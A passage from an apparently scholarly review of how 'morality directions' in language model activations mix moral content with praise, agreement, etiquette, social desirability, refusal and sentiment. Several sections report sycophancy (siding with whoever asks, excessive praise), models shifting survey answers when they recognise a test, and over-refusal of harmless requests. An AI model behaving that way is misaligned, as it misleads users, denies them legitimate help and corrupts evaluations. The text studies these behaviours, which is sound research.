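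In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Steering also separated praise from agreement. Adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and changed the rate of either kind of agreement by at most half a point. The separation was less clean in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where praise changed by 39 points and the more affected kind of agreement by 8.

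These models therefore represent approving of what a user says differently from praising the user, and a morality direction could overlap with one and not the other. The friendly verbs at the positive end of Schramowski and colleagues' direction, such as "compliment" and "congratulate", suggest that it may overlap with praise. However, the experiments of Vennemeyer and colleagues contain no moral material, and telling a user "You are brilliant" is quite different from describing a stranger's good deed. Praise for what someone has done is more like describing a good deed, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of the excessive praise in models' replies is of this kind, exaggerating the quality of the user's contribution.

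Agreement may divide further into separate mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced it to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small set of early heads transmits an opinion the user has stated. A different set suppresses the model's original answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?"

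Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single direction, even though it covers separate behaviours, because the difference of means picks up every quality that the labels lump together. A morality direction computed from labels that lump ethics together with etiquette would likewise pick up both.

### Etiquette in moral datasets

Large collections of everyday moral judgements often contain such labels. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) is a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about 104,000 situations. The workers had to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old, and a five-year-old has to learn table manners as well as honesty. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) quotes three of the rules, which workers wrote about posts in an online forum for confessions:

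- "It's wrong to sleep around."
- "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace."
- "It's rude to mislead people about your health."

The last rule uses words about manners for a deception, while the first uses words about morality for conduct that many people consider a private matter. The wording of a judgement is therefore a poor guide to the kind of standard behind it, and researchers lose even that guide when they simplify the labels. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for the safety of language models, puts "it's rude" and "it's wrong" under the same label, "it's bad". A direction computed from that label would average bad manners with racism, which is also labelled "it's bad".

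*Social Chemistry 101* can help reduce this confound in its data. It also records how much cultural pressure there is to follow a rule and whether the conduct is legal, so a researcher could use these ratings to pick examples of good and bad conduct under equal pressure.

The commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of short first-person scenarios, has a related weakness. Liga and colleagues quote a scenario labeled "acceptable", in which someone trains an enormous dog to shake hands with people, and one labeled "unacceptable", in which someone smothers a crying baby. Neither concerns etiquette, but training the dog is ordinary and harmless rather than good, so a direction could separate such scenarios by how normal or shocking they are.

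The mixture of custom and morality in training data affected the answers of Delphi, an early model trained to judge everyday conduct, partly on Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi 16 descriptions of conduct that was strange but not immoral, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People had rated these an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them "wrong". Its verdicts mixed custom with morality. However, nobody extracted a direction in that experiment, and a model with only a few kinds of verdict to choose from might pick "wrong" for anything odd.

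### Etiquette inside models

Liga and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about directions. In all 14 models, their polarity direction from non-moral pairs had a cosine between 0.72 and 0.94 with the one from moral pairs. But only 22 of the 107 non-moral pairs they kept concerned etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. A general good–bad axis would therefore explain the high cosines at least as well as a special link between morality and manners would. To support a special link, a direction from etiquette pairs alone would have to be closer to the moral direction than directions from the other non-moral norms are, and Liga and colleagues do not report that comparison.

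They did make a similar comparison for attention heads. In each model they had picked the ten heads with the largest effect on the answer to moral prompts. They measured each head's share of the total effect by copying its output from the better version of a pair into the worse one. With prompts that ended in "is socially", the ten heads' share was 1.08 times as large for etiquette pairs as for the other non-moral norms (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.18). Their share for moral pairs was 1.03 times that for etiquette pairs (0.94 to 1.14). The heads' share of the effect was thus similar for breaches of manners and moral wrongs, but it was also similar for other non-moral faults, such as a careless plan or a botched hedge.

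The models could still distinguish morality from manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples, then asked them to complete the phrase "is a matter of" for each pair with a word for one of these categories. The most probable category matched the human annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts. A model can therefore classify an act as only rude and still judge it using mechanisms that it also uses to judge theft.

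Yu and colleagues tried to remove custom from their directions by contrasting moral violations with breaches of convention. They then scored Reddit posts with these directions. At the layer with the best separation, a randomly chosen post with a moral label outscored one from the social-norm baseline 56% of the time for loyalty, the weakest category, and 61% for authority, the strongest. These figures are medians over seven base models, and guessing would give 50%. In the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the baseline posts had the higher median score in a third of the layers, compared with 4% after instruction tuning.

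Such weak separation could mean that the models represent moral and conventional matters in similar ways. It could also arise because Yu and colleagues extracted the directions from tidy one-sentence scenarios but tested them on forum posts. In either case, they made these directions to exclude custom, so we cannot infer from the result how much custom an ordinary polarity direction contains.

### The moral–conventional distinction as a test

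Developmental psychology offers a way to find out. Elliot Turiel distinguished moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) gives wearing a T-shirt to a funeral as an example of a conventional transgression. People tend to regard moral transgressions as more serious, and as wrong even in other places or when an authority permits them. In interviews about school, young children typically say that if the teacher allowed it, wearing pyjamas to class would be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

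Permission is the part of this that is useful for studying a morality direction. A researcher would describe each act twice, once at a school that forbids it and once at a school that allows it, and compare the projections onto the direction. In the following toy calculation, hitting has a moral value of −1 and wearing pyjamas has a moral value of 0, whatever the school's rules. Custom contributes −1 if the school forbids the act and 0 if it allows it.

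| What the direction carries | Hitting, forbidden | Hitting, allowed | Pyjamas, forbidden | Pyjamas, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality only | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Custom only | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both equally | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The difference between the "allowed" and "forbidden" columns shows how much custom affects the score. If the difference is zero for both acts, the direction does not track custom. Comparing hitting with wearing pyjamas would be misleading, because hitting is also more serious and more unpleasant.

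The word "allowed" is more positive than "forbidden", so the experiment needs a baseline in which what is allowed or forbidden is unrelated to the act. The experiment also does not test for valence. Being hit hurts with or without a teacher's permission, so a pure valence direction would produce the same first row as a moral one. No published study appears to have run this test on a morality direction. Yu and colleagues used Turiel's categories for their comparison set but not his questions about authority and place.

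The test also assumes that morality and custom are distinct. Schramowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's sense of what is common largely determines moral norms. Liga and colleagues note that some psychologists treat moral judgement as one use of a broader capacity for evaluating conduct. If these views are right, an accurate model of human judgement should be somewhat sensitive to custom.

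### Social desirability

Psychologists noticed in the 1950s that people taking personality tests claim desirable traits and deny undesirable ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the scales they built to detect this. One item reads "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", an admirable trait that almost no one has.

Language models, like people, shift their survey answers towards what is socially desirable. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The more questions a model saw at once, the further its answers moved towards the desirable end of the traits, for instance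 towards more extraversion and less neuroticism. All the models showed this shift, and it was larger in the bigger and newer ones.

The models' answers probably shifted because they recognised the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random questions with over 90% accuracy. Telling a model that it was being assessed had about the same effect as showing it five questions at a time. Rewording the questions made little difference, so the models were not just reciting familiar items. A general tendency to say yes did not explain the whole shift.

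Those models date from 2024, but later papers also study socially desirable answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which models avoided claiming less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but expressed them in answers to indirect questions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a method from psychology to reduce this bias. It rates 100 personality statements for desirability on a nine-point scale, then makes the model choose between two statements with nearly equal ratings, so that neither is obviously more flattering.

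All of this evidence is behavioural, and it does not automatically apply to directions. If a model processes every example sentence as part of a test, this affects its activations for good and bad sentences equally, and the effect cancels when a researcher subtracts one mean from the other. The desirability of the conduct does not cancel, because the good deeds are also the ones that make people look good.

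Many of the rated statements about extraversion or openness have little to do with morality, yet some are much more flattering than others. A researcher could project these statements onto a morality direction and check whether the score rises with the desirability rating. If it did, the next step would be to compare equally pleasant statements, because desirable traits are usually pleasant too. No study appears to have tried this.

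### Siding with whoever asks

Approval can also mean the user's approval. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how models protect a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people try to maintain in company. A model can do this by affirming the image or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. When a model does this to excess, Cheng and colleagues call it social sycophancy. They score replies to requests for personal advice on whether they validate the user's feelings, whether they are indirect and whether they accept the user's framing of the problem.

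The most relevant test by Cheng and colleagues measures moral consistency by presenting the same conflict from each party's perspective in turn. Two flatmates who quarrel over a broken agreement cannot both be entirely right, but the researchers found that models often side with whichever one is asking. Since the facts of the conflict stay the same, the change in the verdict must come from who tells the story or how they tell it.

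The three scores for single replies are less conclusive, because they respond to warmth. *FIGS* (2026), a rival evaluation, argues that a reply can comfort a user without endorsing what the user did. In one of its experiments, two replies should have been scored differently, but the validation score flagged both and only the framing score distinguished them. In another, replies written to be cold passed all three of Cheng and colleagues' measures, but most failed *FIGS*'s own test of whether a reply gives a suitable amount of emotional support. A measure of moral spinelessness that rises with kindness has much the same problem as a morality direction that rises with friendly wording.

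Whether this tendency shows up in a morality direction depends on the prompts. Sentences about third parties, such as those that Cho and colleagues used, have no user to please. A direction taken from the last token of a prompt in which someone asks "Was I wrong?" is much more likely to reflect the tendency, because the model is about to answer that person. A clean test would be to score both sides' accounts of the same quarrel and check whether the same act gets a higher moral score when the person who did it is the one asking. A difference would suggest that the direction registers loyalty to the user. If the score stayed the same while the written verdict changed, the model's answer would differ from the judgement it represents internally.

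### Harmfulness and refusal

Something like this second outcome occurs in research on refusals. Developers train assistants to decline certain requests, so a model has to learn what it is expected to decline in that role, which may not be the same as what does harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For harmfulness, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. They extracted the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

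Models sometimes mistakenly refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. In these cases, the activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmless requests, but the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmful requests that the model had refused. In effect, the model had represented the request as harmless and was still about to refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues then used steering to check that the directions have different effects. They took harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no, although it readily produced refusals when the model responded to the request itself. They also found that harmfulness directions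 varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, as one would expect if many kinds of harm lead to the same response.

The similarity between the two directions varies by layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, according to *HARC* (2026), their cosine peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers. The kinds of examples compared also matter. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small random samples of the same data reproduced its reference refusal direction almost exactly, with a mean cosine of 0.96. A direction computed from a different contrast between groups of requests had a mean cosine of only 0.39 with the reference direction.

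Harmfulness and refusal, as these studies define them, are both different from morality. Breaking a promise, for example, is wrong, but it is not a request that an assistant could decline. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal still matters for morality directions from chat models, because examples of good and bad conduct are also, roughly, examples of what an assistant may and may not help with. A researcher could compare a morality direction with the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same layer and token. If it were closer to refusal than to harmfulness, much of the moral score would reflect what developers expect of an assistant.

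## Whether approval is a contaminant or part of moral judgement

Calling sentiment a confound assumes that moral content is distinct from sentiment. Many philosophers deny this. Sentimentalists hold that to judge an act wrong is to feel disapproval of it, or at least to be prone to. If they are right, a researcher who removed all approval from a morality direction would remove the moral content as well. Moral realists hold that an act can be wrong whatever anyone feels about it.

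The dispute is about whether a direction that represents approval of an act thereby represents a moral judgement, or only something that often accompanies one. It doesn't depend on whether language models have feelings, because a model can represent people's approval without approving of anything, much as it can represent hunger without being hungry.

### Moral judgement as feeling

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of sentimentalism in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he argues that reason alone cannot discover virtue and vice, so we must tell them apart by feeling. A generous action is pleasing to contemplate, and a treacherous one makes us uneasy. The pleasure is itself our approval, so we do not infer from it that the action is virtuous. Hume adds that the feeling is usually so gentle that people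 mistake it for a thought.

Hume anticipated the objection that many things please us without being virtuous. He replied that "pleasure" covers feelings that have little in common. Good wine and good music both give pleasure, but nobody calls the wine harmonious. Moral approval is likewise a distinct kind of pleasure, which we feel towards people's characters and only when we set our own interests aside. An enemy's good qualities can win our respect even though they harm us. Hume acknowledges that moral approval is easily confused with feelings that come from self-interest, and that people struggle to admit even that an enemy has a musical voice.

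Hume's distinction between moral pleasure and other pleasures counts against treating a general good–bad axis as moral content. An axis that gives a kind act and a sunny day the same score does not separate the two. Even a philosopher who bases morality on feeling can therefore regard general valence as a confound.

A different difficulty is that people often make moral judgements calmly. Course notes from Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, point out that someone can say "that was wrong" while feeling little, whereas "that was disgusting" seems to require some disgust. Prinz's account in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) allows for this. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes moral judgements to express sentiments, which are dispositions to have emotions. A person can disapprove of torture without being upset at the moment, just as someone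 can be afraid of spiders while asleep. For Prinz, an act is wrong if it is the object of such disapproval.

Prinz relies on psychological evidence to claim that emotional responses are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement (Eggers 2022, *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*). This is a much stronger claim than saying that emotions influence moral judgements. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, notes that everyone accepts the influence and that the debate is about how far it reaches. An experiment in which an added emotion shifts a moral rating therefore cannot decide between the two sides, because a realist can explain the shift as a bias.

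### Moral language as the expression of attitudes

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer defended emotivism, a view about moral language, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money", and that the word "wrongly" expresses the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from reporting it. People can express boredom through their tone and gestures without saying they are bored, and such an expression is neither true nor false.

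Ayer rejected the theory that "right" means "generally approved of", because someone can say that a generally approved action is not right without contradicting themselves. He also distinguished using "wrong" to condemn something from using it to report that a particular society condemns it. The second use states a sociological fact, which someone can accept without condemning anything.

On Ayer's view, if one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, neither has stated anything that the other could deny. Ayer accepted this and argued that moral disputes are really about facts, such as a person's motives or the effects of an action. If people agree on the facts and still differ, he thought, they have no arguments left. Pure emotivism later lost most of its support. The first reason given in the Gifford Lectures' *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* is that emotivism denied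 that moral judgements exist, in flagrant conflict with what people ordinarily mean.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that people use moral words mainly to change one another's attitudes. He compared the difference between describing attitudes and changing them to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. In one of his examples, a munitions maker declares that war is good. If he meant that most people approve of war, he would have to give in once someone proved that they don't. But he might insist all the more, since he would have more minds to change.

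Stevenson also considered a more careful definition, in which "good" means what most people would approve of if they knew all about it. In principle, a vote among informed people could then settle any moral question. He objected that someone with a low opinion of the majority could accept the result of the vote and still deny that it had anything to do with goodness.

Morality directions may track custom and social approval. A direction that predicts what most people would condemn carries information about society. Ayer and Stevenson would not call that a moral judgement, even though both explain moral language by attitudes. Prinz might be more willing to, because he thinks culture instils the emotional responses on which moral values rest. Sentimentalists can therefore disagree about whether social approval is a confound.

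### The realist objection

Moral approval is more than pleasure, since people can condemn acts they enjoy and approve of duties they hate. A man may enjoy malicious gossip and still think it wrong. A woman may report her brother to the police for a hit-and-run, feel wretched about it and still think she did the right thing.

These cases refute the crudest form of sentimentalism, but Hume can describe both. The man enjoys the gossip and separately disapproves of it, just as a listener can enjoy the voice of a singer he dislikes. The woman's misery comes from her love for her brother and is a different feeling from her approval of what she did.

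The harder objection is that wrongness does not depend on anyone's response. Suppose everyone with a say in a slave-owning society approved of slavery. A realist says that slavery was still wrong there and that those people were mistaken. If wrongness consisted in their disapproval, they would have had nothing to be mistaken about.

Approval can still be useful evidence on this view. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) describes a theory on which our sentiments detect an objective property, much as we feel heat, and we can then investigate the nature of that property. Skin is a fair guide to temperature, but it misleads anyone who has just been holding ice. A morality direction that tracked approval would be right about many acts but would repeat people's common mistakes.

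### Approval under the right conditions

Sentimentalists reply that not all approval counts. Hume saw that we sympathise more with friends than with strangers, yet think the same qualities equally virtuous in England and in China. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he explains that we correct for our own position by judging people from "steady and general points of view". A loyal servant may inspire warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus, a Roman politician Hume knew from history books, but we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. We know that we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him. Hume compares this to a beautiful face, which gives less pleasure at twenty paces although nobody thinks it has become less beautiful.

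He concedes that feelings often resist the correction, in which case we correct at least our language. A person can therefore sincerely say that two crimes are equally bad while feeling much more strongly about the one that happened next door.

The American philosopher Roderick Firth took the idea further in 1952 by defining moral terms through an ideal observer. *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* (Ben-Moshe) quotes the formula, in which calling something wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (Sayre-McCord, 1994), the observer knows every non-moral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake or passions, and is consistent. This lets the sentimentalist answer that the slave-owners' approval of slavery doesn't count, because they profited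 from it and gave no proper weight to what it was like to be a slave.

Ben-Moshe objects that such an observer is too remote from human beings, and that it is unclear how we could find out the observer's reactions or why we should care about them. He prefers a more modest version based on Adam Smith, a sentimentalist like Hume. Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. When they notice that the people judging them are badly informed or have a stake in the matter, they imagine a fairer spectator. Sayre-McCord likewise argues that Hume's general point of view is less demanding than Firth's. From Hume's point of view, we consider the usual effects of a person's character on those who deal with that person, whereas the ideal observer considers the actual effects on everyone.

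Correcting for partiality can also distinguish moral approval from other kinds. In *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, Kauppinen argues that moral attitudes characteristically result from impartial sympathy with the people an act affects. Admiration for a rich man's yacht doesn't arise this way. But many moral judgements don't either, and the account has to explain why, since people often condemn an act at once, without imagining how it feels to anyone.

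A realist can accept all of this as advice on how to judge well, but holds that a good observer favours acts because they are right. Ideal observer theorists, as Kawall stresses, hold instead that acts are right because the observer would favour them. If the observer never errs, the same acts are right on both theories, so no measurement of a model's activations could support one theory over the other.

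Both sides can also agree that biased approval is a fault. If a direction gave a theft in the next street a lower score than the same theft in ancient Athens, the score would reflect how close the theft was. Hume would correct for this, and a realist would call it an error. The same applies to a direction that gives higher scores to whoever is asking.

### Four meanings of "sentiment"

Much of the philosophical dispute disappears once we ask what "sentiment" refers to in a given text. In an invented account of a betrayal, a man describes the six weeks he spent with another woman while his wife was away nursing her mother. He writes tenderly about long suppers and walks by the sea. His wife never found out, and he is glad he did it. The account contains four things that someone might call sentiment, and a small edit can reverse any one of them without changing the others much.

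| Meaning | In this account | A change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the wording | Tender | He tells the same story in cold, clipped sentences. |
| Pleasantness of the events | Pleasant | It rained for six weeks, and both of them had flu. |
| The speaker's attitude | Glad | He is ashamed of what he did. |
| Approval of the act | An impartial reader disapproves | His wife had freely agreed to the affair beforehand. |

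The tone is a contaminant on every view, because a cold account of the affair describes the same deception as a tender one. Tone can be evidence of what a speaker approves of, but it is not itself approval of the act. This holds even for Ayer, who compares moral words to a tone of horror, because the horror in his example is directed at the theft. The tenderness here is directed at the suppers and the sea, and the same sentences could describe a honeymoon.

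The pleasantness of the events is a contaminant too. Even utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, compare an act's effects with those of its alternatives, and rain that would have fallen anyway makes no difference to that comparison. Hume wrote that "virtue in rags is still virtue", and held that luck doesn't alter our esteem for a character at all.

Whether the speaker's attitude is a contaminant depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Someone who wants to know which moral judgement a text expresses should measure the speaker's attitude to the act, and an emotivist would say there is nothing else to measure. Someone who wants to score the conduct itself should ignore that attitude. Suppose a man is glad that he deceived his wife. Hume and Firth would discount his approval because he has an obvious interest in thinking well of himself, and a realist would not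 think it settles whether the act was right. If he were ashamed, we might think better of him, but he would still have deceived her.

Sentimentalists and realists disagree only about approval of the act itself. For Hume, an impartial reader's disapproval of the affair is the moral judgement, while for a realist it is a response to a wrong that would exist even if nobody read the account. A researcher who sides with the realist would struggle to remove this approval from a direction, because the labels "good" and "bad" come from people who judged the acts. Those people may have used reason rather than feeling, but the labels would look the same either way. Balanced examples can separate moral labels from tender wording or good weather, but separating them from approval of the act would require some acts whose labels conflict with what informed and impartial people approve of, and nobody has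 an independent way to assign such labels.

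## What happens when tone and moral content are varied separately

When writers describe good deeds warmly and bad deeds coldly, a morality direction gives similar scores whether it carries moral content, a general contrast between good and bad, or courtesy and approval. The scores should differ when a researcher changes either tone or moral content and holds the other fixed. If the direction represents only moral content, a warmer description of the same act should leave its score unchanged. If it is a general good–bad axis, warmth should raise the score, and so should fine weather or a winning lottery ticket. If it tracks courtesy and approval, more polite wording should raise the score but fine weather should not.

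### The crossed design

In a crossed design, each level of one quality appears with each level of the other. Suppose a researcher describes several good acts and several bad ones, each once warmly and once coldly, and projects all the texts onto a morality direction. The mean projections might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Warm wording | Cold wording | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good act | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
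| Bad act | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.0 | |

Good acts score 2.4 on average and bad acts −1.2, so the moral effect is 3.6. Warm texts average 1.2 and cold texts 0, so the tone effect is 1.2. This direction is therefore three times as sensitive to the act as to the wording. A researcher who had only the warm good texts and the cold bad ones would see a difference of 4.8 and could not tell that a quarter of it came from tone.

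Averages can also hide a tone effect. In the table, warmth adds 1.2 to good and bad acts alike, but a warm account of a cruelty can read as gloating. If bad acts scored −1.8 in warm wording and −0.6 in cold, warm and cold texts would both average 0.6, so the average tone effect would be zero even though tone moved every score by 1.2. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of tone separately for good and bad acts and check whether it differs, which statisticians call an interaction.

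The relative size of the tone and moral-content effects also depends on which texts are chosen. A tone effect that looks small beside the moral difference between rescues and murders looks large beside the difference between candour and white lies. If people give the warm and cold versions of a text the same moral rating, the rewriting has not changed the act, and a tone effect in the model's score is an error by human standards.

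### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho and colleagues varied grammar and price, rather than tone, separately from moral content. They started with 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very immoral, such as selling counterfeit cancer drugs, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. For one test set, they wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For the other, they kept the grammar intact and added an irrelevant object at four different prices. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

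One group of people rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to +10, with 41 ratings per sentence. The morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. The sentence about the kidney donation scored 9.05 for morality in correct English and 8.66 with four errors, so bad grammar barely affected people's moral judgement.

The researchers then asked language models for the same ratings, and for ratings of economic value on the second set. The table gives the correlations for seven of the models.

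| Model | Morality ratings with human morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar | Grammar ratings with human morality | Price ratings with retail price | Price ratings with human morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
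| Mistral Small 24B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The models rated morality much as people did. Their moral ratings had a correlation of about 0.05 with grammar, the same as people's, and almost none with price. But moral value influenced their grammar and price ratings, which Cho and colleagues call value entanglement. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its price ratings followed the morality of the act far more closely than the price of the object.

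The price result has a weakness that the grammar result lacks. Nobody collected human ratings of economic value, so the models' ratings could only be compared with the retail price of the background object. But the models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and a donated kidney or a water project arguably has some economic value. People given the same instruction might also have considered more than the price of the watch.

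Sentences about atrocities and sentences full of errors are both rare, so Cho and colleagues tested whether the models were just reacting to unusual text. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated only weakly with the moral ratings (−0.149). When the researchers used sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40. Model size also did not predict entanglement, which makes limited capacity a less likely explanation for why models mix the qualities.

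#### Overlap inside the models

The same asymmetry appeared in the activations. Cho and colleagues computed the grammar direction from plain sentences such as "I go to the store everyday" and ungrammatical versions of them. They computed the price direction from names of objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. These examples have almost no moral content, so a data confound can hardly explain why moral value affects scores along these directions, and representational overlap is the likelier explanation.

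In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the test sentences' scores on the morality and grammar directions peaked at 0.75. At the layer where it peaked, errors had no significant effect on the morality score. Moral level and errors both affected the grammar score, and the reported test statistics imply that moral level accounted for about three times as much of its variation as errors did.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation for price was positive in early layers (0.37) but strongly negative in the middle layers (−0.80). Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small showed the same reversal. A single good–bad axis would not produce this reversal, because good deeds and valuable objects should then lie at the same end in every layer.

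The overlap also appeared in the base versions of the three models the researchers compared, so it does not require training on human preferences. They suspect it comes from the many uses of "good" and similar words in ordinary text.

#### Ablating the morality direction

To test whether the overlap affects answers, Cho and colleagues applied their double ablation to the morality direction while the models gave ratings. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and published human ratings of other scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. But the model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation of its price ratings with retail price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small gave consistent results. The intervention had no consistent effect on control tasks such as rating the size of animals.

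This is good evidence that a moral signal had interfered with the other judgements, although the improvement is larger than expected from a reversal. If good acts had made a watch seem expensive, then after a simple reversal they should make it seem cheap, and the ratings would be just as wrong as before. Perhaps later layers restore part of the moral component, so reversing it at one layer is closer to removing it. Correlating the new price ratings with moral value would settle this. The correlation should be near zero if the interference is gone and negative if only its sign has changed.

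#### What the asymmetry supports

On the simplest version of the general-axis view, an ungrammatical sentence should get a lower moral score, and Cho and colleagues found no such effect. But a clean moral score does not require a separate moral representation. Suppose that moral value m and grammar g lie along directions u and v with a cosine of 0.3, and that moral value moves the activations five times as far:

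x = 5m·u + g·v

The score along the morality direction is then 5m + 0.3g, and the score along the grammar direction is 1.5m + g. If m and g vary independently and by the same amount, the morality score has a correlation of only 0.06 with grammar, while the grammar score has a correlation of 0.83 with morality. The correlations differ because the morality signal is stronger, even though the overlap between the directions is the same in both cases.

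The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with a stronger quality than grammar. Sentiment is an obvious candidate, but neither test set varied it. The kidney donation is more pleasant to read about than the counterfeit drugs in all eight of their versions across the two sets, so pleasantness rather than moral value may have influenced the grammar and price ratings.

### Moral and hedonic value

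In an earlier study, *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023) found that a moral score can also reflect hedonic value, which is what benefits or pleases oneself. They used embeddings from GPT-3.5, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text. They could separate both kinds of value from an unrelated control attribute but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although neither is a morally good or bad act.

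The contrast with grammar makes sense if the outcome depends on how strong a quality is and how close it is to morality. People use many of the same words to write about windfalls and good deeds, but quite different words to write about correct verb endings. The embeddings come from an older model, though, and newer models may separate luck from virtue better.

Liga and colleagues examined luck in newer models with 58 pairs of phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the ten attention heads selected using moral prompts accounted for about the same share of the effect for luck as for moral and other norms. When it did, their share for luck was halfway between their share for non-moral norms and their share for pairs about things, such as a harvest. The models thus use much the same heads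 to evaluate luck and conduct, and asking for a moral verdict only partly separates the two.

These results fit the general-axis view better than the grammar result does. But they concern the pleasantness of events, and a direction could track pleasant events without tracking pleasant wording.

### Emotional distractors

A text can also set a mood before the moral question comes up. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories from a psychological database: ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. A pleasant one might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from ordinary duties. They placed each story before moral questions from three existing collections and compared four models' answers with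 and without a story.

In one collection of scenarios, the model chooses between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant story, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the rule-following action fell by over 30% on average in the clear-cut scenarios. Most of this drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability. Comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones isolates the effect of valence, and in the most affected model the unpleasant stories caused an average drop of only somewhat over 10% relative to the neutral ones.

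Even this smaller effect does not necessarily mean that the models judged the act differently. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3 4B reason before answering, it used an unpleasant story about a messy flatmate to infer the user's mood and predict what the user was likely to do. People in a bad mood may well be less helpful, so a model could predict the worse action while still representing it as worse.

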